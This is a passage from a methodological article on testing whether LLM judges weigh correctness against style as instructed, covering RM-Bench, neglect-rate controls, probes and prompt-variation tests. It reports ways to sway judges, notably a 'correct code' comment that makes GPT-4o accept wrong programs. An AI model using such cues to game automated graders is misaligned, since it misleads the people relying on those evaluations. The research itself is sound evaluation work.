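Reber and colleagues prove that this works under the assumptions that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score adds to that of the target quality. The first assumption is doubtful when the target quality is clarity, because a model may add words to make a text clumsy and remove them to make it clear. The side effects also cancel only on average, so the answers in any single pair may still differ in unintended ways.

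Correctness is easier to isolate. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) has a model write two responses that must be identical except for the essence of the answer, which the model encloses in tags. A program can then compare everything outside the tags.

Someone also has to check that the wrong answer is wrong in the intended way. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes a case where many were not. A setting meant for one-word verdicts also limited the length of generated answers, and cut one model's wrong answers in Turkish down to a few words. One judge then picked the faithful answer in only about 64% of the Turkish pairs, compared with 96% in English. The gap held when the sample grew from 50 items to 500, and a follow-up experiment seemed to explain it, but it disappeared once Ballı corrected the setting. The fault was found by reading the raw answers,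 after every statistical check had missed it. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 answers from every condition before computing anything.

Mechanical edits allow a simpler check. Ballı set out to replace a number in each of 50 sentences, deliberately skipped 20 of the replacements, and found all 20 by comparing the text before and after. This comparison shows only that the text changed. It would accept a change from "about 70 °C" to "about 71 °C", although both are reasonable answers, so the new value still needs to be checked by a person, by a program or against an answer key.

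In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Mistral-7B wrote pairs of answers, one to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it, and people inspected the pairs. Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, judged each answer separately. Its verdicts differed in the intended direction in 37.7% of 493 pairs and in the opposite direction in 17.8%. Without the inspection, badly constructed pairs would be an obvious explanation for the reversals.

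The better-written version also needs checking, to confirm that people agree it is better written. *Judging the Judges* compared 30 pairs of answers, each with one in Markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and one in prose. Four of the five judges almost always chose Markdown. GPT-4o's preference appeared to match people's, but the other models' preferences did not. If readers find prose equally clear, a pair that sets correct prose against an incorrect bulleted list tests whether formatting distracts the judge, not how the judge handles a conflict between correctness and clarity.

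### The experiment behind "style outweighs substance"

These checks change how we should read the 2024 study by Feuer and colleagues, who modified Arena-Hard's prompt to define correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, in that order. The judge compared each model's answer with one from GPT-4 on every criterion and then named an overall winner. The prompt included an instruction not to mix the criteria but none on how to weigh them.

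Feuer and colleagues calculated each model's overall score and its score on each criterion, then measured how strongly the two were correlated across models. The correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. They concluded that the judges implicitly reweight the criteria in favour of style and completeness.

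The correlations compare whole models, not individual verdicts, so they do not establish this. Suppose a model beats GPT-4 on both style and correctness in 70% of questions, loses on both in 20%, wins only on style in 5%, and wins only on correctness in the remaining 5%. A judge that uses only correctness and a judge that uses only style would both give the model a 75% win rate. If the two kinds of conflict are equally common for every model, the correctness-only judge's overall scores will correlate perfectly with the models' win rates on style.

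Their own factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlated scores, points to the same difficulty. In 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, the scores for correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one shared factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81. The judge may also have raised style scores to match its overall assessment of the answers. The prompt specified varied, conversational writing without unnecessary lists or generic introductions, yet the model that did best wrote the verbose, bland answers mentioned earlier.

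Their experiment with one model's altered answers is better evidence. They tried four changes, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Change to each answer | Share of the model's score lost |
|---|---|
| Rewritten with as few different words as possible | 8% |
| One salient fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Rewritten in a sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The faults are very unequal in size. In the sample, a long answer about building a chatbot, the factual edit reverses the meaning of one sentence about normalising data, while the sarcastic version mocks the user in nearly every line. A fair comparison would pair one wrong sentence with one sarcastic sentence, or an answer that is wrong throughout with one that is sarcastic throughout.

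The amount of altered text cannot fully explain the scores, though, because the monotonous rewrite also changed the entire answer and lowered the score less than the single wrong fact did. GPT-4o-mini therefore did not weight style in general above correctness, since it deducted heavily for sarcasm and compression but hardly at all for monotony.

The edits also affected criteria they weren't meant to change. The original sample recommends one software library for extracting text from PDFs and another for extracting structured data. The compressed and sarcastic versions name the same two libraries without explaining how they differ, so both lose some completeness. The factual edit advises leaving data inconsistent "to facilitate easy querying", which makes the sentence confusing as well as false.

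In the experiment, the judge penalized the model worryingly little for making a salient error in every answer. But we can't tell from this experiment how much worse a style the judge would accept to get a correct fact.

### Matching the size of the faults

Measuring that trade-off requires several sizes of error and several degrees of bad writing. For the Everest question, the wrong answers could give 72, 75, 85 and 100 °C, and the correct answer could range from slightly awkward to barely readable. Every wrong answer is clearly written, and the judge compares it with each version of the correct one.

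Let $s$ be the wrong answer's lead in clarity and $e$ the correct answer's lead in correctness, both on the scales the prompt uses. Let $p(e, s)$ be the share of verdicts, over many questions, that favour the correct answer. The size of error that just offsets a given loss of clarity is the value $e^*(s)$ at which

$$p\big(e^*(s),\, s\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Under a weighted sum, the two answers are level when the clarity lead times its weight equals the correctness lead times its weight, so

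$$e^*(s) = \frac{w_{\text{clar}}}{w_{\text{corr}}}\, s.$$

If clarity has a weight of 0.6 and correctness 0.4, one point of clarity should offset 1.5 points of correctness. As the correct answer gets harder to read, a judge that follows the weights will therefore choose the clearer answer even when it contains larger errors.

A judge that puts correctness first should reject the wrong answer as soon as the error is large enough to notice, however badly the other answer reads, so $e^*$ stays about the same for every $s$. If a judge uses only clarity, no error is large enough to change its choice, so $e^*$ does not exist. A single conflict pair cannot distinguish these patterns.

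Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, took an early step towards building answers with graded errors. They had GPT-4 write answers of roughly 100 words, some correct and some with one minor factual error. Fixing the length was a good precaution, but GPT-4 wrote each answer from scratch, so the correct and faulty versions could also differ in wording and content.

A useful scale needs descriptions that raters can apply. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) defines nine levels of error severity, from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. On this scale, a wrong year for a major event scores 2 (moderate), and a response built around a wrong central claim scores 3 (major). In a pilot study, human ratings reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels, and LLM judges used most of the half-point levels even less than people did. Four or five clearly different grades are probably enough to test whether evaluators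 weigh criteria as instructed.

People should assign the grades, since models may rank errors differently. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people scored a text with a wrong colour about 20 points lower than one with a wrong age. GPT-4o, scoring from 0 to 100, treated the two errors almost alike. Having the judge under test assign the grades would also hide the problem the test is meant to find.

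The right scale for grading errors depends on the purpose. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) grades deliberately inserted errors by potential harm and separately counts missed errors at the highest harm level. The numerical size of an error would be a poor guide to its harm, because a small change in a dose can matter more than a large mistake in a date.

Raters should also grade correctness and clarity separately. If they match an error with a stylistic fault because both make the answer "equally bad", they build their own weights into the test. A 50–50 split on such pairs would mean the judge weighs the two criteria as the raters do, which may not be how the prompt says to weigh them.

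### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides ready-made answers that vary independently in correctness and style. It has 1,327 questions on general knowledge, mathematics, code and safety. Each question has a right and a wrong answer, both written in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown. The benchmark was built for reward models, which are trained to score answers, but it can also test prompted judges.

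The method for getting wrong answers varies by subject. For general knowledge, GPT-4o inserted factual errors into its own answers, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one correct and one incorrect solution, which they identified with answer keys and unit tests. For safety questions, the wrong response either refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown and summarised the plain text to produce the other styles.

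Comparing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs per question, which Liu and colleagues group by difficulty.

| Right answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Hard pairs are the conflict pairs because the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Normal and Easy pairs are dominance controls if the prompt treats detail and formatting as merits. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence on Schrödinger's cat and only slightly less, 4.47, to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". Adding a few words to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

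The first three rows below come from Liu and colleagues and the last three from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69.5 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 64.8 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 72.2 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
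| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 82.6 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 96.0 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

In the original ranking by Liu and colleagues, the model with the best average scored below chance on Hard pairs, in which the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. A year later the best model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 93.5% on Hard pairs, so a model of that size can learn to resist style almost completely. SOLAR does better when the wrong answer is more elaborate, which suggests that it has the opposite bias and prefers concise answers.

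The average score can be misleading. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B has a higher average than Nemotron-340B-Reward but scores more than eight points lower on Hard pairs. In *Patterning in Practice* (2026), an attempt to remove a reward model's bias raised its Hard score from 42.4 to 52.6 and lowered its Easy score from 87.6 to 82.0. Its average rose by only 1.7 points, although its response to style had changed considerably.

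Recent results for prompted judges are mostly averages. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists 73.1 for GPT-4o, 74.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89.8 for the much newer Qwen3.5-27B. Giving Qwen3.5-27B an organised set of evaluation procedures and tools raised its score to 91.5, but pasting general guidance and reference material for each question into the prompt lowered it to 74.9. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report 61.0 for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, more than 13 points below the *Skill-RM* figure. The model version or the prompt may account for the gap, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Chen, Zhao and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter judge scored 75.7 overall, with 93.9 on safety and 64.2 on code. These comparisons don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

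RM-Bench has two limitations as a test of weighing. First, its styles differ in much more than appearance. In the general-knowledge questions, a concise right answer averages 40 tokens (words or parts of words) and a wrong one with Markdown averages 489. The longer answer probably contains more useful information, so a judge told to value completeness might legitimately choose it. Second, even within the detailed style, wrong answers average 406 tokens and right ones 351, so the wrong answers have a slight length advantage in pairs that are supposed to be balanced. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) makes the effect of style easier to see by keeping the right answer concise and varying only the wrong one. Accuracy generally fell as the wrong answer gained detail or Markdown, most sharply in general knowledge and safety.

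The other limitation of RM-Bench is that it always counts the right answer as the winner. A judge that ignored style would score 100%, so the benchmark can detect neglect of correctness but not of a secondary criterion. Each question already has six answers, which form 15 pairs, but RM-Bench scores only the nine that pair a right answer with a wrong one. The other six pairs compare two right or two wrong answers in different styles, and would show whether style decides the judge's choice when correctness doesn't.

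### Edited answers and natural ones

Edited pairs may be easier or stranger than the ones a judge evaluates in practice. A single wrong number in an otherwise perfect explanation is convenient for testing, but a model that gets the number wrong will often get the explanation wrong too. The mathematics and code questions in RM-Bench are a compromise. GPT-4o made those errors without being asked to, but a wrong solution may take a different approach from the right one, so the two can differ in more than the error.

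Besides rarely containing conflicts, natural pairs seldom have a separate label for each criterion. The labels they do have can be unreliable, so a judge can be marked wrong for picking the better answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces 15 doubtful labels in the chat questions of RewardBench, an older benchmark, to the way its makers chose the winners. They took two models with very different win rates and labelled the stronger model's answer as better, checking the ranking by hand but without separate criteria for content. In one case, the user asked for a brief description, and the answer labelled as better padded it out to a paragraph. In another, the answer labelled as better invented two classes of pigment.

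Some studies use both kinds of material. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) has judges grade solutions by real students and, as a control, 224 solutions written by language models. The clinical study also examines natural errors in unmodified runs, though it uses the benchmark's own grader and a rule-based checker for this. A test of weighing should start with edited pairs, since only they provide known differences of several sizes. A few dozen natural conflict pairs, on which people agree about each criterion, can then show whether the judge behaves the same way on ordinary answers. If it prefers the more correct answer in the edited pairs but the more polished one in the natural pairs, the inserted errors were probably too easy to spot.

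## Checking that the judge can see the difference it is asked to weigh

A judge that picks the clear 85 °C answer over the clumsy 70 °C one may have missed the error, or may have detected it and chosen the better prose anyway. The verdict is the same either way, but the fixes differ. A judge that misses errors needs a reference answer, a tool such as a search engine, or a more capable model, and telling it that correctness comes first won't help. A judge that detects the error but doesn't count it needs a clearer rule or a program that combines its component scores.

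Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, call a missed fault a "judgment error" and use "judgment bias" only for verdicts swayed by irrelevant features. They criticize earlier benchmarks for counting both as bias. In one of their examples, the wrong answer gives the square root of 36 as 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". A judge that prefers this answer may have failed at arithmetic rather than shown bias. *JudgeProfile* similarly separates what a judge perceives from what it prioritizes.

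Giving a judge the right answer doesn't always help it catch an error it missed. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that when a reference answer contradicted what a judge had learned in training, the judge tended to follow its training. The problem shrank when the reference matched what the judge had learned. A judge that learned that water boils at 85 °C on Everest might therefore still mark 70 °C as wrong, even when the reference gives 70 °C.

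### The correctness-only control

A control helps to separate the two faults. We give the same judge the same pair again, with correctness as the only criterion and the rest of the prompt and the settings unchanged. We test both answer orders, each in a fresh context, because an earlier verdict left in the conversation could influence the new one. If the judge picks the correct answer both times, we count the judge as having seen the error.

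We then look only at the pairs with seen errors and ask how often the correct answer loses when the prompt names clarity as well. Call this the neglect rate:

$$\text{neglect rate} = \frac{\text{pairs seen and then lost}}{\text{pairs seen}}.$$

Suppose a test has 400 conflict pairs, and the instructed rule makes the correct answer the winner in all of them. With both criteria in the prompt, the judge picks the clear but wrong answer in 220 pairs, a raw loss rate of 55%. The control shows that it saw the error in 300 pairs, of which it lost 120. It missed the error in the other 100 and lost all of those. The neglect rate is 120/300, or 40%, and the raw figure mixes this with the missed errors:

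$$0.75 \times 40\% + 0.25 \times 100\% = 55\%.$$

Another judge could have the same raw loss rate without neglecting correctness at all, if it missed the error in 220 pairs and chose correctly in the other 180. Rewriting the rule might help the judge with 40% neglect, but it would not help this one.

If the rule gives clarity a weight of 0.6, some losses are correct under that rule, so we have to leave those pairs out of the calculation. To test whether a judge neglects clarity, we run the same control with clarity as the only criterion.

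### Lucky passes

The control is noisy, so selecting pairs on a single answer biases the result. Suppose that in the 100 pairs where the judge misses the error, it guesses at random when asked about correctness alone. If we show each pair once, about 50 of these will pass by luck. The judge then chooses wrongly on them when clarity is added to the prompt, which raises the measured neglect rate to 170/350, or 49%. Requiring the right choice in both orders cuts the lucky passes to about 25 and the rate to 45%. Running both orders three times and requiring six right choices leaves one or two lucky passes, and the rate is again close to 40%.

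A strict requirement also discards good pairs. A judge that sees an error but answers wrongly in 5% of presentations gets all six right only 74% of the time. Accepting five out of six keeps 97% of such pairs and admits about 11 of the 100 guessed pairs, which seems a reasonable compromise. Pairs near the threshold probably contain the subtler errors, so the neglect rate may change with the threshold, which is worth checking.

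The verdicts on both criteria are also noisy, so some of the 120 losses might have happened even if the prompt hadn't mentioned clarity. To estimate how many, we can run the correctness-only prompt once more on the pairs we kept and count the losses. Only losses beyond that number are evidence of neglect.

Results from Zhou and colleagues show how much this can matter. They took pairs with a known better answer and added a distraction, like extra length or a claim that most people preferred the worse answer. Like the neglect rate, their measure counts only pairs that the judge got right beforehand. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed from right to wrong on 384 of 3,777 such pairs (10.2%), but it also changed from wrong to right on 291 others. If the distractions had no effect and both rounds were equally noisy, the two numbers would be about equal. The difference of 93, about 2.5% of the pairs it first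 got right, is therefore probably closer to the real effect than 10.2%. Noise explains much less of the result for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which changed from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on 118.

### Judges that recognise a conflict and still pick a side

The closest published use of this control comes from fact-checking. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) gave judges 150 claims whose evidence the dataset's annotators had labelled as conflicting. The judges could answer that the evidence was conflicting, and the prompt forbade them to pick a side in such cases. GPT-5.6 Terra still ruled that the evidence supported or refuted the claim in 44 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 45.

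Xu then gave each judge the claim and evidence in a fresh context and asked only whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases it had judged wrongly, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of its 45. When the evidence was one-sided and their verdict had been right, they reported a conflict in only 7.5% and 11.6% of cases, respectively. Most of the wrong verdicts therefore did not come from failing to understand the evidence. However, nobody independently checked the dataset's labels, so some of the unrecognised conflicts may not be conflicts.

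Xu also tested the control. A judge had to recognise the conflict in at least 70% of the cases where its own verdict had been "conflicting", and to report a conflict in fewer than half of the one-sided cases. Two other judges, gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4, recognised only 56% and 54% of the conflicts they had already reported, so Xu drew no conclusion about them. In the Everest test, a clear answer and a clumsy one that both give 70 °C would provide a similar check. If the control allows ties, a judge that calls either answer more correct is responding to something other than correctness.

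Xu checked whether a judge's hesitation would show that it had noticed a problem, using the probabilities the model gave to the possible verdicts as it wrote one. In 57 wrong verdicts, "conflicting" was never among the twenty most likely continuations. The model's answer was already fixed before it reached the verdict, so the second query was necessary to find out whether it had noticed the problem.

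Recognising a conflict when asked about it is weaker evidence than noticing it unprompted, because the correctness-only prompt may lead a judge to check a temperature it would otherwise have skimmed past. The neglect rate may therefore include errors the judge never looked for as well as errors it noticed and discounted. Xu partly addresses this with a version in which the judge first listed the evidence for and against each claim. GPT-5.6 Terra still picked a side in 27 of the conflicting cases, and in 18 of those it had just listed evidence for the other side, so a failure to look can't explain those 18 verdicts.

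### Looking inside the judge

With open-weight models, researchers can also examine the numbers a judge computes internally while it reads the answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers which answer people preferred. They used answer pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people 45.6% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing, while the probe agreed 84.6% of the time.

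Much of that gap could be an artifact of the benchmark, since always choosing the shorter answer would score 79.9%. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. Some information about quality was therefore present in judges that gave the wrong verdict. As they point out, this doesn't show that the judges used it.

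On JudgeBench, where picking the better answer depends on difficult questions of fact and logic, the same kind of probe scored 54.8%, and the judges' own verdicts, averaged over both orders, scored 54.5%. These judges seem to have missed most of the errors, although a more powerful probe might find something that this one did not. The two benchmarks illustrate that a judge can have the information it needs on one set of questions and lack it on another, which is why it matters to run the control on the actual test pairs.

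### When style changes the correctness verdict

Early experiments gave reason to doubt our assumption so far that a judge asked only about correctness answers only about correctness. For *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 texts, including summaries and paraphrases, and devised 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage a single quality. One edit added spelling mistakes, another contradicted the source, and another deleted a sentence. Human annotators checked a sample to establish which ratings each edit ought to change.

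GPT-3.5's ratings changed even for qualities that the edits had not affected. Contradicting the source lowered the non-contradiction rating by 3.68 points, as it should, but it also lowered the fluency rating by 2.80. Spelling mistakes lowered the grammaticality rating by 3.65 and the non-contradiction rating by 1.22. The judge also missed some real damage, since deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness rating by only 0.11.

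The edits differed in size. In the published sample, the contradictory version changes a claim in every sentence, while another edit only negates one sentence. That smaller edit lowered the non-contradiction rating by 0.61 and the fluency rating by 0.25. But size alone cannot explain why false content would make a grammatical sentence less fluent. GPT-4 detected the intended damage better than GPT-3.5 but was worse at keeping the other ratings unchanged. Instructing the judge to use only the given criterion led to small, unstable improvements.

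Both models are long superseded, but somewhat newer ones have a related problem with code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked judges only whether programs correctly solved a task. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect program. They then changed comments and variable names or added unused functions, none of which affects what a program does. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on the Python programs.

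| Change to the program | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Variables renamed with random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| Comment calling the author a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| One unused function | 77.7% | 67.2% |

GPT-4o missed the fault in 37% of the unmodified wrong programs. Adding the comment "correct code" lowered its rejection rate by 12.1 percentage points, so it missed at least 19% of the faults it had previously caught. The prompt asked only about correctness, so the judge had no second criterion to weigh. Renaming the variables with random letters also made the judge more likely to accept wrong programs, even though it makes code harder for people to read.

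Moon and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before judging the Python programs. This reduced the average shift from 8.4 to 4.1 points on incorrect programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct ones. The "correct code" comment still caused a 6.7-point drop on incorrect programs. Writing tests also lowered the judge's accuracy on unmodified programs from 71.6% to about 67%.

If style can affect a correctness verdict, a judge might fail the control on the Everest pair because the right answer is clumsily written, even though it would recognise 70 °C as right in a well-written answer. We can detect this by adding a correctness-only comparison from the four-version design, between a right and a wrong answer that are both clear, and interpreting the two results together.

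| Correctness only, both answers clear | Correctness only, conflict pair | Both criteria, conflict pair | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | none |
| right | right | wrong | sees the error but does not count it |
| right | wrong | wrong | lets style affect its view of correctness |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | misses the error |

Combining separate component scores in code would help the judge in the second row, but it would not be enough for the judge in the third row, whose correctness score is already distorted.

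### How well judges separate criteria in Multi-Crit

Multi-Crit, the benchmark of answers about images, amounts to a large version of this control. Xiong and colleagues asked judges about one criterion at a time and told them to ignore everything else. Three people labelled each pair of answers on every criterion. The benchmark has 425 prompts and 782 conflicting criterion pairs, meaning two criteria on which people preferred different answers.

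It uses three measures. Accuracy on all criteria is the share of items on which the judge gets every criterion right. Trade-off sensitivity is the share of conflicting items on which the judge names different winners for at least one conflicting pair of criteria, even if it gets them the wrong way round. The conflict matching rate counts a conflicting pair of criteria only if the judge gets both right. Suppose people prefer answer A for completeness and B for factual accuracy. A judge that chooses A for both has missed the trade-off. A judge that chooses B for completeness and A for factual accuracy gets credit for sensitivity but not for matching.

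The table shows the results, in per cent, for five commercial judges and one of the best open-weight ones. The open-ended tasks include describing images, and the reasoning tasks include mathematics and puzzles.

| Judge | Open-ended: all right | Trade-offs | Conflicts matched | Reasoning: all right | Trade-offs | Conflicts matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 32.8 | 64.6 | 43.1 | 53.2 | 83.5 | 65.8 |
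| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31.8 | 64.1 | 42.3 | 36.5 | 83.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.4 | 66.0 | 44.9 | 41.3 | 84.4 | 55.2 |
| o3 | 31.1 | 62.6 | 42.7 | 44.4 | 82.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5 | 29.8 | 62.6 | 38.5 | 45.2 | 78.9 | 56.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 30.4 | 64.1 | 33.7 | 37.3 | 75.2 | 47.7 |

The sensitivity scores look weak compared with chance. A judge misses the trade-off only if it names the same winner on every criterion. With three criteria, a judge that tossed a coin for each would do this a quarter of the time and score 75%. A judge that was right 70% of the time on each criterion, with independent errors, would score 79%. The best judges on open-ended tasks were right about 70% of the time on each criterion but scored about 66%. The comparison is rough because the number of criteria varies between items, but it suggests that these judges tended to favour the same answer across criteria, even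 when each criterion came in a separate query.

On the reasoning tasks, o4-mini's errors look more independent. It was right on 81% of individual criteria. If its errors were independent, we would expect it to score about 85% for sensitivity and 65% for matching, and it scored 83.5% and 65.8%.

These scores don't measure how often judges fail on ordinary answers, because the pairs are unusually hard, especially for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the three judges that Xiong and colleagues used to filter out easy pairs. The judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do considerably better. In the reasoning tasks, the two final answers in each pair are either both right or both wrong, so those tasks don't test whether a judge would catch a wrong temperature.

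Clarity was also hard to judge. On the open-ended tasks, judges agreed with people about which answer was clearer at most 68.8% of the time. When clarity is the secondary criterion, a control that asks only about clarity could therefore remove many pairs before we can measure how the judge weighs clarity.

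## Changing the criteria while the answers stay the same

Most of the tests so far change the answers. We can also keep both answers the same and change the criteria in the prompt. If the judge really weighs a criterion, then removing it, reversing it or changing its stated weight must change the winner of the pairs it decides, while rewording it must not. Because the judge reads the same two texts each time, a difference between them in length or layout can't explain why a verdict changed, though it can still explain why a verdict stayed the same.

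### The prompt versions and what each should do

Suppose again that the clear 85 °C answer scores 5 for clarity and 2 for correctness, and the clumsy 70 °C answer scores 2 and 5. The base prompt weights clarity at 0.6 and correctness at 0.4. In the last column of the table, the clumsy answer is replaced by a more readable 70 °C answer that scores 4 for clarity and 5 for correctness.

| Prompt version | 85 °C (5, 2) against clumsy 70 °C (2, 5) | 85 °C (5, 2) against readable 70 °C (4, 5) |
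|---|---|---|
| Base | 85 °C | 70 °C |
| Paraphrase of the base | 85 °C | 70 °C |
| Weights swapped | 70 °C | 70 °C |
| Clarity removed | 70 °C | 70 °C |
| Correctness removed | 85 °C | 85 °C |
| Irrelevant criterion added | 85 °C | 70 °C |

Swapping the weights should change the winner of the first pair but not the second. If $s$ is the 85 °C answer's lead in clarity and $e$ is the other answer's lead in correctness, the two are level when clarity's weight is

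$$w^* = \frac{e}{s+e}.$$

The correct verdict changes when clarity's weight crosses 0.5 for the first pair and 0.75 for the second. Moving the weight from 0.6 to 0.4 should therefore change the verdict only for the first pair. Anyone who swaps weights without calculating these thresholds may penalise a judge for correctly keeping its verdict.

A judge that always goes by clarity picks 85 °C in every row, so it fails on the first pair when the weights are swapped and when clarity is removed. A judge that looks only at the heaviest criterion gets the whole first column right, but it fails on the second pair under the base prompt, where it picks the 85 °C answer even though that answer leads by only one point in clarity and trails by three in correctness.

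An irrelevant criterion is one on which the answers tie, such as whether they are in English. If it takes a share $v$ of the total weight and the other weights shrink in proportion, A's lead changes from $\sum_k w_k x_k$ to $(1-v)\sum_k w_k x_k$. The lead keeps the same sign, so the same answer wins.

A judge may apply correctness as a criterion even if the prompt doesn't mention it. If correctness is deleted from the prompt and the judge still picks 70 °C, that may be a reasonable reading of the prompt. The prompt should therefore include an explicit instruction to ignore correctness. Full reversals, such as "prefer the less correct answer", are even stranger requests, and a judge may fail to follow them for reasons unrelated to how it weighs criteria. Swapping the weights is a more natural request, but the criteria should stay in the same order on the list because reordering them is a separate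 test.

We suggest using pairs on which the judge has already passed the single-criterion controls, because a judge that can't detect the error has no basis for changing its verdict. When the winner should change, we count a success only if the judge is right both before and after the criteria change, because a judge that guesses will change its verdict in half the pairs but be right both times in only a quarter.

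We also need to report a judge's stability under rewording alongside its response to real changes, because a judge could do perfectly on either measure without using the criterion. Chen and colleagues note in their work on edited scientific claims that a judge that always returned the same verdict would be perfectly stable, and one that changed its verdict after every edit would be perfectly responsive.

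### Separating a real change from noise

Some verdicts change even when the prompt doesn't, so changes after a paraphrase mean little until we compare them with changes after an identical rerun. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, did this for a change of scoring scale. They turned "5 = excellent" into "1 = excellent", left the criteria alone, and converted the new scores back to the old scale. Their measure is

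$$\Delta = A_{\text{rerun}} - A_{\text{reversed}},$$

where $A_{\text{rerun}}$ is the share of scores that match between two identical runs, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that match after the scale is reversed.

On a set of news summaries, reversing the scale affected Gemma-4-31B more than gpt-5.4, although they kept similar shares of their scores (80.8% and 81.9%). In an identical rerun, Gemma reproduced 97.7% of its scores and gpt-5.4 only 86.2%. Compared with the rerun, reversal therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for gpt-5.4. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement was lower under reversal than in the rerun in 34 of 35 combinations. In 25 of them, the drop was more than two points and its confidence interval excluded zero.

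Reversing the scale is a harsher test than an ordinary paraphrase because it breaks the convention that higher scores are better, but the same subtraction works for any rewording. Clarity may need more of these checks than correctness, because for six of the seven judges, the reversal had its smallest effect on consistency with the source, which a judge can check, and its largest on coherence or relevance. For the seventh, gpt-5.4, consistency was the most affected.

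Adding or removing a criterion can also change the scores on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference" and measures it by comparing verdicts on the same criterion when the other criteria change. One test used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of criteria whether it judged them one at a time or all together. Only 36% of answers got the same verdict on every criterion, which is about what we would expect if each answer had nine criteria and each verdict had an independent 11% chance of changing.

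The same study added criteria from unrelated conversations to prompts about scientific questions. Qwen3-32B then kept all its original scores for only 20% of answers. With about seven or eight criteria per answer, this corresponds to roughly one score in five changing. Random variation can't explain much of this, since the models gave the same judgment at least 98% of the time when rerun with a different random seed. We can't tell how many pairwise verdicts would have changed, because the judge scored answers one at a time, and a shift that affects both answers in a pair equally doesn't change the winner.

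Removing one criterion from the prompt can change how the evaluator scores the others, which makes the removal test harder to interpret. If the verdict changes when we remove clarity, the evaluator may have given clarity weight, or the removal may have changed the correctness score. We can estimate the second effect by removing a criterion on which the answers tie, since that criterion's weight shouldn't affect which answer wins. We have evidence that clarity had weight only if removing it changes more verdicts than removing the tied criterion does.

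### Pairs that each answer can win

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced a large set of answer pairs in which the criterion alone determines the winner. GPT-4 Turbo wrote two answers to each request and two criteria, each favouring a different answer. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion asks for nutritional and historical facts and the other for the economic impact. People who judged a sample of 100 agreed with the intended winner 97% of the time.

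Without a criterion, every judge scored about 50%, as expected when each answer is correct half the time. With the criterion, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1% and Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 85.0%. Even if no pair contained two errors, GPT-4 Turbo was right under both criteria in at least 80% of pairs, and Llama in at least 70%. However, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the material itself and was instructed to produce pairs with an obvious winner.

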